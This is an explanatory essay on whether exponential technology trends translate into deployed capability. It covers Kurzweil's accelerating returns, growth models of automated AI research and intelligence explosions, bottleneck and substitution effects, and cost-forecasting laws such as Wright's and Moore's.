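# Exponential technological progress as a premise: when fast innovation becomes deployed capability and when it does not

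## The argument from accelerating progress and its terms

Technology forecasts often begin by observing that some measure of a technology grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. The standard example is the computing power that a thousand dollars buys. Forecasters infer from such a trend that large effects on work, wealth or safety are near. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, is the best-known version of this argument. Kurzweil wrote mostly about computers, but people now make the same argument most often about artificial intelligence (AI).

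Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure of the technology grows exponentially.
2. Its growth rate will stay steady or rise.
3. The measure tracks useful capability.
4. Use follows capability soon.
5. So large effects are near.

Any one of the four premises can be false while the others are true. A trend may look exponential only because someone picked the years that fit. Growth may be real but then stop, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat when the food runs out. A technology may work well but go unused because nobody has changed the contracts, training or law around it.

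The third premise fails less visibly. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Perplexity follows a straight line on a graph, but nobody can say in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, raises a similar doubt about a far more realistic measure, GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on job tasks from across the US economy. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, probably at a cost of millions of dollars, but Epoch AI still regards such tests as a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

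Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, taking the earlier ones as given, should be only about 41% sure that all four hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is not the probability of large effects, which can occur even if a premise fails. For example, a technology that stopped improving years ago may still change an industry once firms learn to use it.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil holds that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces the tools for the next, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In computing, engineers use existing machines to design new ones, which then shorten the next round of design. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, so the exponential rate itself grows, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth.

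His main evidence is a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curve upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil also estimates that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. This assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade and counts each decade at its doubled rate. The first decade then yields 20 years' worth, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. (Smooth compounding gives a little under 15,000.) The arithmetic is easy to check, but the assumed doubling rate is harder to verify. Computer speed per dollar is calculated from machines with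 known speeds and prices, while the claim that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade rests on Kurzweil's own list of paradigm shifts, his term for fundamental changes of approach. That list runs from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and another historian would choose different entries.

A small mathematical model accompanies the essay. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to power. With a and b as constants:

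V = a·W and dW/dt = b·V, so dW/dt = ab·W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then adds N, the total spending on computation, which grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = ab·N·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now ab·N, and since N rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, which makes the growth of knowledge double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution simplifies to an exponential in time squared, which grows more slowly, but his starting equations and the curve he fits to his data both give double exponential growth.) This result depends mainly on the assumption that doubling computing power always doubles the flow of useful ideas, however many the engineers have already used up.

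Kurzweil accepts the obvious objection that exponential trends run out of resources, but only for a single method. He saw Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an S-curve that would end by 2019 at the latest. He counts it as the fifth computing method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expects a sixth, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over. The four past transitions are decent evidence that new methods do take over in computing, but weaker evidence that the next one will come on time, and weaker still for technologies with no such history. Kurzweil's reply also makes his own law hard to test, because a believer can read any slowdown as the gap between two methods.

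Kurzweil derived dates from the computing trend. He put the capacity of the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection) and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power around 2023. He argued that an error in the brain estimate would hardly matter, because at the doubling time of that period a factor of 100 would shift the date by only about six years. This tolerance for error makes exponential arguments strong if the trend holds. He called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected scientists to obtain the "software of intelligence" by copying the design of the brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, gives the two dates he has since repeated most: 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 for the "Singularity",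 when people merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

### Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth does not always look fast. A mathematical report in Inference compares a series that adds 10 at each step with one that doubles, both starting from 1. After five steps the adding series is larger, at 51 to 32, but after ten the doubling series has reached 1,024 and the adding series only 101.

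With a few more data points, it is easy enough to tell a doubling series from a straight line, but much harder to tell it from superexponential or logistic growth. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shortens; Kurzweil's double exponential is one kind. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then slows towards a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1 and at first double about once per period. The superexponential has completed t + t²/100 doublings by period t, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

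| Period | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 82 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 399 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 12 | 804 | 4,096 | 11,113 |

Up to period 4 the three columns lie within about 13% of one another, too close for most measures of technology to tell apart. By period 12 the largest figure is nearly 14 times the smallest. Suppose the effect people care about needs a level of 10,000. The superexponential curve reaches it just before period 12 and the exponential a little after period 13, while the logistic curve never does. Kurzweil's point that a misjudged target changes the date by only a few years therefore holds only if there is no ceiling below the target. A ceiling is also hard to see coming, because the logistic curve makes its largest absolute gains around period 10, when its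 growth rate has already fallen by half.

### A recent version about AI

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restated the argument in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The "again" refers to the Covid-19 pandemic. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes him recalling that politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the exponential trend had made its scale obvious. He thought that talk of an AI "bubble" repeated the mistake. Part of his evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the best systems had reached about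 two hours, and that figure was doubling roughly every seven months.

From this he forecast that AI models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, which at seven months each would take until late 2026, so he was allowing for some acceleration. On METR's measure, the forecast came true early. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is good evidence that the trend continued over those months, but much weaker evidence that offices can hand a day's work to a machine, because the measure covers software tasks and requires the model to succeed only half the time.

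Rising test scores also differ from rising infections in the pandemic, because better scores have no effect until somebody puts the system to use. A virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should, and the infections are themselves the harm that people fear.

Whether AI progress is exponential or superexponential is disputed. In *The twilight of the chatbots*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick finds that several measures of the work AI can do are rising faster than exponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters disagree strongly about how far to expect such a pattern in time horizons, and that their assumptions about it can lead to vastly different predictions.

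At least Kurzweil's mechanism, in which tools help to build their successors, now has a direct counterpart in AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself. If these figures are about right, AI is noticeably speeding up the development of its successors, at one company and for now. Growth models address how long such a loop can sustain itself.

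### From invention to diffusion

So far the argument has concerned what a technology can do. Several stages separate that capability from its effects on the world, as online flight booking shows. The invention was the internet, which let distant computers exchange information. The product was an airline's website that displayed seats and took payment. First adoption came when some travellers trusted the site with their card numbers while others still phoned a travel agent. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through its possible users, together with the changes needed to accommodate it. In this case, airlines reorganised their sales, agents found other work, and customers came to expect a ticket on a screen.

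Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, use the same sequence. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their view that later stages also influence earlier ones, because inventors need to learn from products in use. Where a system can learn without the outside world, progress can be extremely fast. AlphaZero, a program that trained by playing against itself, took three hours to become better at chess than any human. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for some twenty years, because each version has to be tested in field trials. If most valuable work resembles driving more than chess, slow adoption will also slow the growth of capability, which would weaken the second premise of the argument as well as the fourth.

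Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the delay but expects it to be short. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he described one fast exponential in the models' capability and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large food distributor does, because the distributor must first put it through legal, security and compliance checks.

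Patel doubted that diffusion explains much. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though new employees are slow to train and hard to vet. An AI system can read all of a firm's files in minutes, and the firm can copy one that has performed well. If firms still prefer the employee, perhaps the system cannot yet do the job. Amodei answered that obstacles to adoption are real even when a tool works and is easy to install. Both can be right about different jobs. Low use is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that organisations are slow to adopt the system or that test scores exaggerated what it could do.

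### Two meanings of "timeline"

A "timeline" in a forecast can refer to either of two dates. The capability date is when a system can first do something under test conditions. The deployment date is when people widely use it for that purpose, at the scale and reliability they need. Two forecasters might both expect a system to pass every test of tax accounting by 2028, but one might expect firms to rely on it by 2030 and the other by 2055.

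In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor published an opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*. Later that year, members of both camps wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat human experts on all the capability benchmarks (standard tests) in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agreed that they would not be very surprised if AI in 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

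The two groups agreed about the benchmark scores but made very different forecasts. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that for at least the next 50 years there would be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. The two groups disagree partly about capability itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a laboratory can produce strong AGI without long experience of real use. The rest of the disagreement is about how much a benchmark score means outside the test.

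Forecasts have changed since then, mostly on one side. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI systems. Their forecast is for when AI will reach a capability, in one kind of work inside a few companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility of self-improving AI but still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

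## Growth models: when research speeds itself up and what can hold it back

Economists treat technology as something that research produces, with existing technology as one of the inputs. Their standard equation for this is the ideas production function, which goes back to growth models by Paul Romer in 1990 and Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (such as the number of researchers) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. Better instruments make new ideas easier to find, which raises φ, but earlier researchers have found the easiest ideas, which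 lowers it. Romer set both exponents to 1. Jones objected that the number of researchers had grown greatly over the twentieth century without a matching rise in economic growth, and argued for a φ below 1.

### With a fixed number of researchers

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·S^λ·A^(φ−1). If research effort stays fixed, only the last factor can change, so whether the growth rate falls, stays constant or rises as A grows depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1. In the table, each case starts at A = 1, with δ·S^λ set to 1.

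| Time | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

If φ is below 1, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's first equation. If φ is above 1, technology passes every finite level before a fixed date.

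That date is easy to work out for dA/dt = A^1.2. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/A^1.2, and adding up these times from 1 to any level A gives

t = 5·(1 − A^(−0.2))

As A grows, A^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so t approaches 5 but never passes it. The first doubling of A takes about 0.65 units of time, and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five units of time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1.

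Most industries seem to be in the first column. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates of φ are well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and the next section gives the measurements. Progress has continued in these fields because research effort kept growing. If effort grows by n% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at n·λ/(1−φ). Economists call the ratio λ/(1−φ) the returns to research effort, or r. It equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. With an r of 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year keeps technology growing by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

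### When the technology does the research

AI could change this because it may do the research itself. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to the technology, so that S = k·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ)

The exponent on A is now λ + φ, so growth is superexponential if λ + φ is above 1, which is the same as r above 1. This condition is much easier to meet than φ above 1. In a field with φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, growth gradually slows with a fixed human workforce. If machines do all the research, the exponent is 1.2 and progress follows the last column of the table.

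*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why research effort might grow in proportion to A. If A is the efficiency with which AI systems run, doubling it lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A is the efficiency of training, doubling it yields a better system rather than more copies. Research effort then doubles only if the better system is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

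Their co-author Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has argued for several years that AI could meet the condition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden model what might follow once AI can do all of AI research. Besides r, the result depends on how much the automated researchers speed up progress at first, how far software is from its limits, and how quickly the benefit of adding parallel researchers shrinks.

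The numerical case relies heavily on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r in three subfields of AI, which are based on historical data. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of −0.01, so λ + φ is 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

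These estimates are quite uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, and the researchers measured effort by counting authors on published papers, which is a rough proxy for work inside AI companies. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. But the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

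The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because most models cap λ at 1. If λ were 1 and φ stayed where it is, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. (Anyone who refitted the data with that cap would probably get a higher φ as well, because the data pin down the ratio better than its parts.)

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the wider economic case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), are more doubtful. In 2024, they and Ho surveyed estimates of research returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that the survey found λ + φ may be above 1, though the evidence is imperfect and differs from field to field. Erdil and Besiroglu have also argued, with Matthew Barnett, that a shortage of good training data could hold AI back. A larger automated workforce does not by itself remove that shortage.

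The usual reply to the data objection is that AI can now generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect this to work for AI research too, since an AI system can test whether a change to its own software helps. They are less confident about biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. The objection is therefore weaker against faster AI research than against the broader claim that AI will soon be good at everything.

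Davidson and the doubters both find that software progress does not accelerate on its own and would need AI to do the research. They disagree mostly about how much confidence a few noisy estimates deserve. Two of the three intervals include values on both sides of the threshold, so the doubters seem right that nobody should be confident that AI meets the condition, but these intervals don't justify confidence that it fails either.

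### How long each round takes

Few if any users of these models expect technology to become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the infinity depends on the unrealistic assumption that improvements feed back into research instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

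In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI does all the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But if each new generation of chips takes at least, say, three months to build, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so speed never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each generation. If each generation doubles the speed, growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of three months.

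Ord thinks this pattern is fairly likely for AI as a whole. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the cycle, continue exponentially at a faster rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and level off near some ceiling.

The projection by Chan and colleagues runs into this limit early. By the ninth doubling, software quality has to double in about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold gain. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its initial training or by shortening training. Chan and colleagues mention both but say it is unclear how far either can go.

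### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

The models so far assume that AI can do all of the research. If it can do only part, the remaining work may limit the overall pace of research.

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a job 100-fold and does nothing for the other 20%. If the job used to take 100 hours, the part AI speeds up now takes 0.8 hours and the other part still takes 20. The total is 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so the speedup could never be more than 5-fold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

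Once a machine is fast, the share of the job it covers matters more than its speed. If a machine does 80% of a job, raising its speedup from 100-fold to 10,000-fold increases the overall speedup only from 4.8 to just under 5. Extending the 100-fold machine to 90% of the job nearly doubles the overall speedup, to 9.2.

Even the 4.8-fold figure assumes that people move to the work that remains. In a firm with 80 programmers and 20 reviewers, a machine that makes the programmers 100 times faster produces a long queue for review. The firm completes no more projects than before until some programmers learn to review.

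The slow part of the job, which took up 20% of the hours at first, now takes up 96%. William Baumol described the same effect across whole economies in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet, which needs as many musicians and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. As factories become more productive, they pay higher wages, and orchestras have to raise their pay too or lose their players. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying concerts, teaching and nursing anyway, these slow sectors take up a growing share of spending, and overall growth depends more and more on them. A technology can thus transform an industry and also shrink its share of the economy by making its products cheaper.

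### Why the elasticity of substitution decides the result

The 5-fold ceiling holds only if the job needs its parts in fixed proportions. Often people can do more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. For example, a company might run a thousand cheap automated tests rather than ask an expert to devise the best one.

Economists describe this flexibility with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With x as the output of each automated task and y as the output of each human task, it is

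output = [0.8·x^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.2·y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of task can replace the other. If the relative price of one rises by 1%, buyers reduce its relative quantity by about σ per cent. At σ = 0, the proportions are fixed. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes x^0.8·y^0.2.)

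If AI speeds up the automated tasks b-fold and people divide their time optimally, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of [0.8·b^(σ−1) + 0.2]^(1/(σ−1)).

| Speedup of the automated 80% | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 100-fold | 4.8 | 13 | 40 | 80 |
| 10,000-fold | 5.0 | 23 | 1,585 | 8,000 |
| Without limit | 5 | 25 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

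So a ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1, but its height depends heavily on σ. The ceiling is 5-fold at σ = 0, 25-fold at 0.5, and nearly 10 million-fold at 0.9. Showing that tasks are complements is therefore not enough to show that the bottleneck will matter in practice. It is also hard to infer σ from a modest speedup. At a 10-fold speedup, the columns for 0 and 0.5 differ by only about a third, even though the ceiling at 0.5 is five times higher.

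In AI research, people worry most about experiments. Researchers supply ideas, but they need computing power to test them, and automated researchers might simply wait in line for chips. Whitfill and Wu put this into the ideas production function by combining research labour and computing power with a CES function. If AI does the labour and the number of chips is fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

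- With σ above 1, λ + φ has to be above 1, as before.
- With σ below 1, φ alone has to be above 1, because research effort runs into a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu find the second condition fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which research needs experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. More efficient software does not help in this version, because it makes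 the experiments and the full-size models cheaper by the same factor. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs computing power and researchers in fixed proportions.

The first estimate allows for an explosion and the second nearly rules one out, even though both come from the same 27 yearly observations. Part of the data is also guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Current data do not settle the main question, which is whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models.

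### Automating more of the work over time

A bottleneck also weakens if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Older models merge the two, so in them enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

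In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research is the human workforce multiplied by (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With α at 80% and σ at 0, the ceiling is 5-fold, as in the earlier example. With his chosen σ of 0.61, it is about 62-fold, and each halving of the share of tasks that only humans can do raises it nearly sixfold. An explosion therefore does not require full automation, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

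But efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, more and more automated researchers are held up by the same human tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of chips is spread more thinly over a growing number of tasks. Each doubling of the total research done so far has to more than double both the automated workforce and the ceiling that human tasks impose.

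Tadepalli estimates the first figure at 1.07 doublings (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the second at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). When he sampled his uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of draws, which suggests that people who focus on the tasks AI still cannot do may be looking at the looser constraint. However, the model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers, not what they need for training and experiments. If σ for experiments is close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, 49% is too high.

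### Whether current feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question: is the feedback in AI research already strong enough to keep accelerating progress if companies stopped adding people and computing power? They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they reduce the condition for it to a product of three numbers:

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

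Each factor measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If an initial increase in research effort leads to a larger further increase through these steps, progress accelerates.

For the first factor, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1. The third factor is about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The remaining factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a new model that scores one point higher on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

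Hardly anyone has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Respondents to a METR survey of technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

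These figures support the conclusion that current feedback does not sustain itself, but not strongly, because the conclusion is sensitive to the first factor, for which published estimates differ widely. One estimate, which includes every part of AI development, is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But effort may be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

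The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on what the latest model adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect this added effect to be growing, because an extra point matters more once AI can do substantial research. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress can be fast even below the threshold, because companies are quickly adding people and chips, and better AI earns more revenue to pay for them. AI can also speed up research without the gain compounding, so we can't tell from METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving at about twice its historical pace whether the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds the opposite case, in which feedback becomes self-amplifying before anyone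 can see an acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. If training a model involves two costly steps and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the cost, as in the 80% example. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, software that runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only double in speed. In one test, METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors could still gain 1% for about $2,500 of labour. This result comes from a single run on one task, but it is some of the more direct evidence that automated research can run out of easy ideas.

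Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to a narrow range of tasks. AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these include much of the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a rapid rise in such skills more likely in the near term than a rise in the broader abilities that most jobs need. The third premise of the original argument about exponential progress could then fail even while the first two held more strongly than before.

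### Conditions and parameter values

Models like these can show what an acceleration requires. Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, because r may be below 1. An explosion may also be possible before every task is automated, because σ may be high or the remaining tasks may soon be automated.

The values have to come from somewhere else, and small differences have large effects. Take full automation, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a φ of zero, and ask when progress becomes ten times faster:

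| Returns to research effort, r | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | never |
| 1.0 | never |
| 1.2 | 31 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months |
| 3.2 | 5 months |

All of these values are within the range of estimates Chan and colleagues cite. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

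More data will not remove every difficulty, because there is no agreement on what A should measure. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A claim that AI progress is superexponential may therefore be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Researchers have also tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

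AI companies already have some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Randomised trials could measure how much more productive each new model makes researchers.

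## Price and performance records: how far past trends predict later ones

Growth models depend on parameters that are hard to measure. Price records allow a more direct test of the first two premises, that a technology improves exponentially and that it will continue to do so. Many technologies have decades of recorded prices, so researchers can extend the trend from the data up to some past year and compare it with later prices. Forecasters call this a hindcast.

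### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any cost that falls exponentially with time, as well as for transistor counts:

cost = p₀·e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the initial cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the drift, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. The drift is negative if a technology is getting cheaper. For transistors it is −0.50, so the cost falls by about 39% a year and halves every 1.4 years.

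Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture by Theodore Wright. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.33, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, so a firm that has built a thousand aircraft wastes less time and metal on the next one.

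If production stops, cost keeps falling under Moore's law but stays the same under Wright's law. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for every possible year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

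Wright's law and Moore's law perform similarly because production has also tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, Wright's law becomes cost = constant × e^(−wrt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −wr. For example, a product that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and doubles it every three years, also gets 20% cheaper every three years. The database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially to distinguish the laws, so forecasters can't tell from these records whether a trend would continue through a slump in production.

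The comparison also shows why a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. One of the other formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, lets cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. Either time or production could explain the same decline in cost, so the formula could not reliably separate their effects.

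### Cost trends as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of the cost and n is a random shock that differs from year to year. The standard deviation of these shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. For transistors K is 0.24, so in a typical year the change in log cost is about 0.24 above or below its average of −0.50.

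Suppose a shortage of materials pushes a product's price 20% above its trend line. A forecaster who has fitted a straight line to the log prices will predict that next year's price is back on the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, and the trend continues from the higher price. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

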